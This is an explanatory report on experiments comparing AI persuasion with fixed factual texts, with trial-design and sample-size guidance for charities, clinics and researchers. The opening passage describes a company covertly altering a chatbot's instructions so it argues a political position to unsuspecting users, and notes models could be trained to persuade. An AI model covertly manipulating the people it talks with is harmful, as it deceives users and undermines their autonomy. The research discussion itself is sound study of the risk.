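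The argument is convincing for the case the experiment tested, in which a company quietly changes a chatbot's instructions. But the tenfold gap between the open conversation and the covert arguments comes from an uneven comparison, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people had heard the covert arguments days or weeks before the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as effects did in the British experiments, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, only twice the estimated 0.07 SD among people who heard the covert argument.

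A later analysis also weakly suggests that the effect fades. Among people whose chats gave the chatbot an opening to make the argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those who heard it was 0.14 SD. The estimate was 0.09 SD when the researchers included openings from the whole final week. People's own behaviour determined who was in these groups, so the difference may have other causes.

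A determined company could also go further than this study did by training a model to persuade, instead of just adding an instruction, or by having it draw on biased sources. Kalla acknowledges both possibilities and adds that even a small effect could matter in a close election. But some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual, including the payments and the choice of an issue on which people hold their opinions loosely.

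The result applies less directly to charities and clinics, which don't need to hide their aims. Someone who opens a vaccine chatbot has already chosen the subject. But these organisations still have to get people to open the chatbot, and a fixed text may work better for that. In Kalla's study, a short article in the service's daily news digest might have reached some of the people with whom the chatbot never found a chance to raise the subject.

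### Effect per reader and number of readers

The average effect on everyone an organisation contacts is the share who engage multiplied by the effect on those who do. In Kalla's covert result, 51% of people engaged and the effect on them was 0.07 SD, so the average effect was roughly 0.034 SD.

A text that many people read can have a larger total effect than a more persuasive conversation that few people finish. If 3,000 people read a factual page that raises intentions by 6 points, 1,500 people would have to finish a conversation that raises them by 12 points for it to have the same total effect.

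The break-even share is the text's effect divided by the conversation's. The immediate effects in five experiments give very different values:

| Experiment | Fixed text | Audience a conversation needs, as a share of the text's readers |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues: beliefs about the Kirk assassination | Fact sheet | 13% |
| Sehgal's screening trial: intention to take a stool test | Expert page | 54% |
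| White and colleagues: donations to a malaria charity | Static AI message | 62% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: policy opinions | Static AI message | 66% to 71% |
| Sehgal and colleagues: HPV vaccination intention | Official text | 111% |

A chatbot that corrects a new conspiracy theory could be worthwhile even if most people ignore it, because the fact sheet had so little effect. An HPV chatbot would need a larger audience than the official page to have the same effect. These shares are rough because each depends on two uncertain estimates. The first is especially uncertain because the fact sheet's effect was so small.

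They also assume that volunteers respond as paid participants do. People who seek out a conversation may be more open to the message or may already agree with it. In the British policy experiments, participants could stop after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. Some were evidently interested, though they had already signed up for a study. Hackenburg and colleagues say that perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion is whether people are willing to hold such conversations outside a survey.

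In their later study, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each person. A campaign may therefore gain more by showing a decent factual page to twice as many people than by making its chatbot 20% more persuasive.

### Telling readers that an AI wrote the message

Outside an experiment, a charity or campaign may have to disclose that it used AI. Evidence on how disclosure affects persuasion is mixed. It cancelled the gain in Niu and colleagues' fundraising experiment, but AI labels did not reduce persuasion in the research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

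The type of message may explain the difference. A fundraising letter often depends on the reader's sympathy for the person who seems to have written it, and that sympathy may weaken if the reader learns that no such person exists. A policy argument depends more on its claims, which a reader can judge regardless of who wrote them. No experiment described here randomised both the label and the type of message, so this explanation is a guess.

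Knowing that the other party is an AI doesn't prevent persuasion. Participants in Kalla's study had used the chatbot service for weeks. Those who had the open conversation rated the chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than those who chatted about a neutral topic (by 1.55 SD), but the conversation still changed their attitudes. Persuasion doesn't seem to depend on believing that an AI is a neutral machine either. Kalla cites work by Boissin and colleagues in which AI conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking with a human.

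People's beliefs about an AI's motives may matter more than knowing that an AI wrote the message. Kalla also cites DiGiuseppe and Robison, who found that language models become less persuasive when people see them as politically biased, and Orchinik and Rand, who found that a brief lesson in AI literacy helped protect people against political persuasion by AI. A label saying only "written by AI" may therefore have less effect than one that also explains the AI's purpose.

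Disclosing the source can also matter for the factual text. Many readers trust a national health service, so an experiment that removes its logo from a vaccine page to match an anonymous chatbot removes part of the advantage the page has outside the experiment.

### Field trials and their comparison conditions

Two field experiments with language models have measured effects outside a single survey session, but neither compared AI with a static factual text. In Kalla's experiment, the comparison groups used an ordinary chatbot. In the Chinese school trial by Hou and colleagues, the comparison parents received only the usual local promotion of the HPV vaccine.

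Sehgal and colleagues suggest that trial may have had better results than theirs because it gave people two weeks of access and used a weaker comparison. Parents in their own trial had one short session.

Sehgal's own vaccination figures are too imprecise to settle the question. Compared with no message, the odds that a child had been vaccinated after 45 days were 1.57 times as high with the official text (interval 0.82 to 3.03) and 1.72 times as high with the default chatbot (0.89 to 3.31). Either message could have produced a useful gain or none, and the two estimates are too similar to give a reason to prefer the chatbot.

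Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, so practice is ahead of the trial evidence. A campaign that sends such messages to everyone learns how many people reply, but not how many would have voted the same way after an ordinary text. To find that out, it would have to send the ordinary text to a randomly chosen group of voters instead.

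### Whether cheap repetition can offset the decay

Sceptics can point out that few people start a persuasive conversation and that most of its effect fades within weeks. Kalla adds that those who do raise politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change. Researchers have found larger persuasive effects in experiments than in the real world since at least the 1950s.

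One reply is that an AI can repeat itself at almost no cost. Suppose a conversation moves opinions by 10 points and 40% of the effect remains a month later. If the person has a new conversation every month and each adds another 10 points, the effect builds up to almost 17 points just after a conversation and falls to about 7 just before the next. Repetition would then sustain the effect but not increase it without limit.

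The same arithmetic applies to a fixed text. If a message moves opinions by 7 points and half of that effect remains after a month, monthly repetition produces a peak of 14 points and a low of 7. Between contacts, the text would be about as effective as the conversation, and people may be more willing to read for a minute each month than to talk for nine minutes. Conversations might have an advantage if each one can raise something new, since people have little reason to reread the same page.

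Both calculations assume that each repetition works as well as the first, and the evidence gives some reason to doubt this. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports an experiment in which 2,588 people received one or three messages about climate change, either two days or a week apart. Repetition made the effect last longer, but only in the short term. In Kalla's study, seven weekly surveys found no detectable effect of the covert chatbot and no clear sign of one building up.

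However, those were short messages and passing remarks. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that future research study repeated conversations, because people who use a chatbot every day could encounter its arguments many times. A test would need to repeat full-length conversations over several months and give another group new factual texts on the same schedule.

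## Designing a trial that isolates the AI message, and reading a null result

Even a trial of a single message needs several groups, because an AI appeal can differ from a fact sheet in three ways: a language model wrote it instead of a person, it argues instead of just informing, and in a conversation the reader can reply. Five groups are enough to measure these differences separately.

### What each pair of groups measures

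The invented charity example can be extended to all five groups. In each, the table gives the share of people who donate.

| Group | Donation rate | Change from the row above | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 20% | – | – |
| Neutral factual text | 26% | +6 points | Information |
| Human-written persuasive text | 24% | −2 | Persuasive style |
| Static AI message | 28% | +4 | AI authorship |
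| AI conversation | 31% | +3 | Interaction |

In the table, the AI message did 2 points better than the factual text. Persuasive writing by people did 2 points worse than the factual text, so the AI message did 4 points better than the human writing.

The letters trial in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) was harder to interpret because it lacked a no-message group. Such a group is tempting to leave out because it seems to add little.

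Each comparison isolates one feature only if the two groups are otherwise alike. The same people should write the factual text and the human appeal, or a difference in skill could look like an effect of style. They should also be skilled writers, since a weak comparison text would make the AI message look more effective than it is. Everyone, including the no-message group, should see the same donation page with the same request, because being asked may itself increase giving.

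Every group should also be told the same thing about who wrote the text. Otherwise, the trial partly measures how people react to an AI label. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how talking with AI affects people's values, used a good method for comparing a conversation with a fixed text. Its comparison group read a fixed AI response with the same AI-assistant header and message format, but no reply box.

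Giving each group only one text is risky because an unusually good or bad text could decide the result. Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, had a model write 20 essays on each topic and gave each participant one at random. Human-written texts need the same variety, preferably from many writers. Recruiting more participants can't make up for having only two or three texts.

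### Matching facts, length and time

A conversation may do better than a text simply because it contains more facts. Alavi and colleagues controlled for this by using the same five arguments, each with a supporting fact, in an essay, a chatbot conversation and a text-based game about recycling or public transport. In the two interactive versions, participants could not press the button to end the session until the system had presented all five facts. The essays were written to persuade, though, so the study compares formats and doesn't test persuasion against neutral information.

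Matching the facts removes one of AI's advantages, its ability to find a relevant fact for almost any objection. Researchers who want to know what the exchange itself adds should still match the facts. Those who want to know whether a charity should use a chatbot should let it use any accurate facts it can find, though if it does better, they won't know why. With enough money, they could include both matched and unrestricted conversations.

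Length and time are harder to match together, because a conversation with 600 words of AI text takes longer than reading a 600-word page. Matching word count guards against an advantage from extra text, and requiring equal time guards against one from extra attention. But requiring equal time also makes people read a page they might otherwise have skimmed. The best compromise is probably to match words and facts, and record the time.

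Another approach is to start with a full conversation and remove one feature at a time. *Just the Facts* reports two experiments of this kind on conspiracy beliefs. In the first, with 1,290 people, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument cut the effect by about 7 points (interval 3 to 11). Halving the length of its replies did not detectably weaken the effect, although it also reduced the number of factual claims by about a third.

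The second experiment, with 903 people, isolated the effect of interaction fairly well because the same model either wrote one tailored message or held a conversation. Compared with an unrelated chat, the message lowered belief by 10.3 points and the conversation by 13.1. The message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, but the interval ran from 58% to 101%, so a conversation may add a good deal or nothing.

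### One act, and everyone in the analysis

To limit false positives, researchers should choose one costly act, such as giving away money that participants have earned, as the main outcome before they collect any data. They also need to decide beforehand which groups to compare, since five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons.

Measuring behaviour again later helps distinguish a lasting change from a brief reaction. In a donation trial, researchers could offer participants a new bonus a month later without repeating the message. In a vaccination trial, they could check official records, which would also cover people who don't return for a second survey.

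The analysis should include all participants in their assigned groups, whether or not they finished the message. This prevents selection after randomisation, which may have distorted the letters trial. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), a guide to planning medical trials, cites a review of 322 comparisons in which analyses that departed from this rule found larger effects.

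In a donation trial, the rule is easy to follow, because someone who quits before reaching the donation page has not donated. In an attitude trial, researchers have to make assumptions about the missing answers. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, 5.1% of the conversation group left without a final rating, compared with 0.8% of the single-message group. Counting everyone who left as unchanged reduced the conversation's lead over the message from about 2.8 points to 2.2. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against relying on such simple substitutions, which can introduce bias and make the intervals too narrow. It is safer to test several assumptions, including the least favourable ones.

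People who ignore the message dilute the average effect. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) reports simulations in which analysing everyone underestimated the effect on people who were paying attention. Keeping only those who passed a few imperfect attention checks also gave biased estimates. The diluted figure is usually still the useful one for a charity or clinic.

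Researchers can also reduce the number of people who drop out after being assigned to a group. *The Online Laboratory* (2010), a guide to internet experiments, recommends first giving everyone the same dull but well-paid task, and assigning people to groups only afterwards. Those who are likely to quit then tend to do so before they know whether they will get a short text or a long conversation.

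### How many people the trial needs

For a yes-or-no outcome such as donating, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

*p* is the base rate, the share who would donate anyway, and *d* is the difference in that share the researchers want to detect (not the standardised effect). Both are proportions, so 5 percentage points is 0.05. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% two-sided test, the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size *d*, and the 2 accounts for both groups' results varying by chance.

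| Difference sought | People per group, if half would donate anyway |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 100 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 3 points | about 4,360 |
| 1 point | about 39,000 |

The formula is a good approximation. For rates of 40% and 50%, it gives 389 people per group if *p* is the average of the two. This matches the figure in *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from the MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge.

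Because the difference is squared, halving it quadruples the number of people needed, so a trial large enough to compare an AI message with no message can be far too small to compare it with a factual text. In the charity example, detecting the AI message's 8-point lead over no message takes about 450 people per group, while detecting its 2-point lead over the factual text takes about 7,700.

The second petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues had the same imbalance. Roughly 100 people per group could have been enough to detect its 20-point effect compared with an unrelated chat. But even with about 1,000 people per strategy, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 6 points or more between two strategies, and the best and worst were just 7.5 points apart.

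A wrong guess about the base rate can also leave a trial too small. Powdthavee and colleagues planned for 1,000 parents per group to detect a 5-point gain, assuming that 20% would donate. But 46% of the parents who read the report donated, and at that rate the formula gives about 1,560 per group instead of about 1,000. The researchers analysed between 480 and 660 per group, so the trial had only about a 40% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points.

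Rare acts can require very large trials because messages tend to have smaller absolute effects on them. This can outweigh the formula's *p*(1 − *p*) term, which reduces the required sample when few people act. Raising a donation rate from 50% to 55% is a 10% relative increase. The same relative increase in an act that 2% of people perform is 0.2 percentage points, and detecting it would take about 77,000 people per group.

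Other features of the design add to the total:

- If only 70% of people read the message, a 5-point effect on readers becomes 3.5 points on average, and the trial needs about 3,200 people per group instead of 1,570.
- If the researchers make three main comparisons and correct for that in the simplest way, they need about a third more people.
- For average amounts instead of yes-or-no choices, the number per group is 15.7 divided by the square of the standardised effect, or 1,570 for an effect of 0.1 SD.

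The no-message group can be smaller than the others because the trial only needs to detect larger differences against it. With 500 people in that group and 4,360 in each of the other four, the trial could detect a gain of about 7 points over no message, and 3-point differences among the texts and the conversation. This design needs about 18,000 people, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

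### When a null result is informative

A null result is useful if it rules out effects large enough to matter, and how large that is depends on the use. Suppose an AI appeal would cost a charity £30,000 more than a fact sheet, it would go to 100,000 people, and each additional donor is worth £10. To break even, the appeal would need to bring in 3,000 more donors than the fact sheet, an advantage of 3 percentage points.

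This threshold is the smallest effect size of interest. Researchers should set it before they see the results, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that makes the trial look conclusive. With the threshold in place, they can check whether the confidence interval excludes it. In two invented trials, the AI message leads the factual text by the same single point:

| | Small trial | Large trial |
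|---|---|---|
| People per group | 600 | 6,000 |
| Donated after the factual text | 50% | 50% |
| Donated after the AI message | 51% | 51% |
| 95% interval for the AI's lead | −4.7 to 6.7 points | −0.8 to 2.8 points |
| 90% interval for the AI's lead | −3.7 to 5.7 points | −0.5 to 2.5 points |
| Excludes differences of 3 points or more? | No | Yes |

Neither trial detects a difference, but the charity can base a decision only on the large one. The large trial's data don't fit well with a 3-point lead for the AI message, so the charity can keep the fact sheet. After the small trial, the AI message could still quite possibly be 5 points better than the fact sheet, or 3 points worse.

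An equivalence test formalises this check with two one-sided tests, one against an AI lead of 3 points and the other against a lag of 3 points. To pass both, the estimate must lie inside each limit by more than 1.64 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of chance error in the estimate). In the large trial, the standard error is 0.91 points. The estimate is 2 points below the upper limit and 4 points above the lower one, or 2.2 and 4.4 standard errors, so it passes both tests. In the small trial, the standard error is 2.89 points, so the same distances are only 0.7 and 1.4 standard errors, and the estimate fails both.

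Passing both tests is the same as having a 90% confidence interval entirely between −3 and 3 points. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on one side. A charity that only wants to know whether AI is worth paying for needs just the test that can rule out an AI lead of 3 points or more.

An effect can be both statistically significant and too small to matter. With 40,000 people per group, the same 1-point lead would have a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.7. The AI message would be better than the fact sheet, but not by enough to justify the cost. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* recommends calling a result inconclusive if the trial finds neither a significant difference nor equivalence. It also recommends that researchers who claim equivalence state the limits they used, since "no meaningful difference" could mean less than 1 point or less than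 10.

Showing that two messages are about equally effective can take more people than detecting a difference. If the true difference is zero, a trial needs about 4,800 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 3 points or more in either direction. If the AI message is actually 1 point better, the trial needs about 7,700 per group, because the true difference is closer to the 3-point limit.

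A null result can rule out a large difference without ruling out a small one. In *Just the Facts*, one version of the AI had instructions to inform people instead of persuading them. It lowered conspiracy belief by an estimated 0.6 points more than the standard version, with an interval from 3.7 points less to 4.9 points more. The standard effect was 10.9 points, so the result is good evidence that an AI keeps most of its effect when instructed only to inform, but it doesn't rule out a loss of 3 points.

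The donation result in the letters trial is less conclusive, because its intervals include the 5-point gain the researchers designed the trial to detect. Hölbling and colleagues also found no significant difference when they tested whether AI's lead over human persuaders was larger in conversations than in single messages. But they had only four estimates for conversations and eight for messages. Their interval ranges from a lead 0.20 SD larger in conversations to one 0.10 SD smaller, so the test did little to settle the question.

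### "Significant" for one message and not for the other

Many papers compare each message with a control group and treat the one with a significant effect as more effective. Suppose a trial has 800 people in each of three groups, and 44% donate after no message, 48% after a factual text and 50% after an AI message. Compared with no message, the AI message raises the donation rate by 6 points (*p* = 0.02) and the factual text raises it by 4 points (*p* = 0.11). A journalist could truthfully report that only the AI message significantly increased donations.

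But the AI message leads the factual text by only 2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 6.9, so the trial gives little reason to prefer either. The two *p*-values look different because one result falls just within the usual threshold for significance and the other just misses it.

Even a wide gap between two *p*-values can mean little. Andrew Gelman gives an example in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019). If two identical experiments produce *p*-values of 0.005 and 0.2, their estimates are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. The difference between the estimates has a larger standard error than either one alone, so the gap is only about 1.1 of those larger standard errors. Chance could easily produce that gap, yet most readers would call the first result strong evidence and dismiss the second.

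The remedy is to compare the two messages directly and report the difference with its confidence interval. Hróbjartsson and colleagues give a similar warning about subgroups, such as when a message has a significant effect on women but not on men.

### A checklist for published claims

*CONSORT 2025 statement*, the current standard for reporting randomised trials, has 30 items. A reader who wants to know whether an AI message changed behaviour more than facts did can start with eight questions:

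1. What did the comparison group receive? Only a good factual text can show what the AI adds to information.
2. Did both groups get the same facts and the same request to act? If not, the AI may have done better because of what it included, not how it was written.
3. Did the researchers record an act, or did they ask about opinions and plans?
4. Did they name that outcome before collecting the data?
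5. How many people did they assign to each group, and how many did they analyse? Large or unequal losses can create an effect or hide one.
6. Do they report the difference between the AI message and the factual text, with an interval? Separate comparisons with a control group are not enough.
7. If they found no difference, does the interval exclude the smallest one that would matter?
8. Did they measure the act again later, and how many people did they reach?
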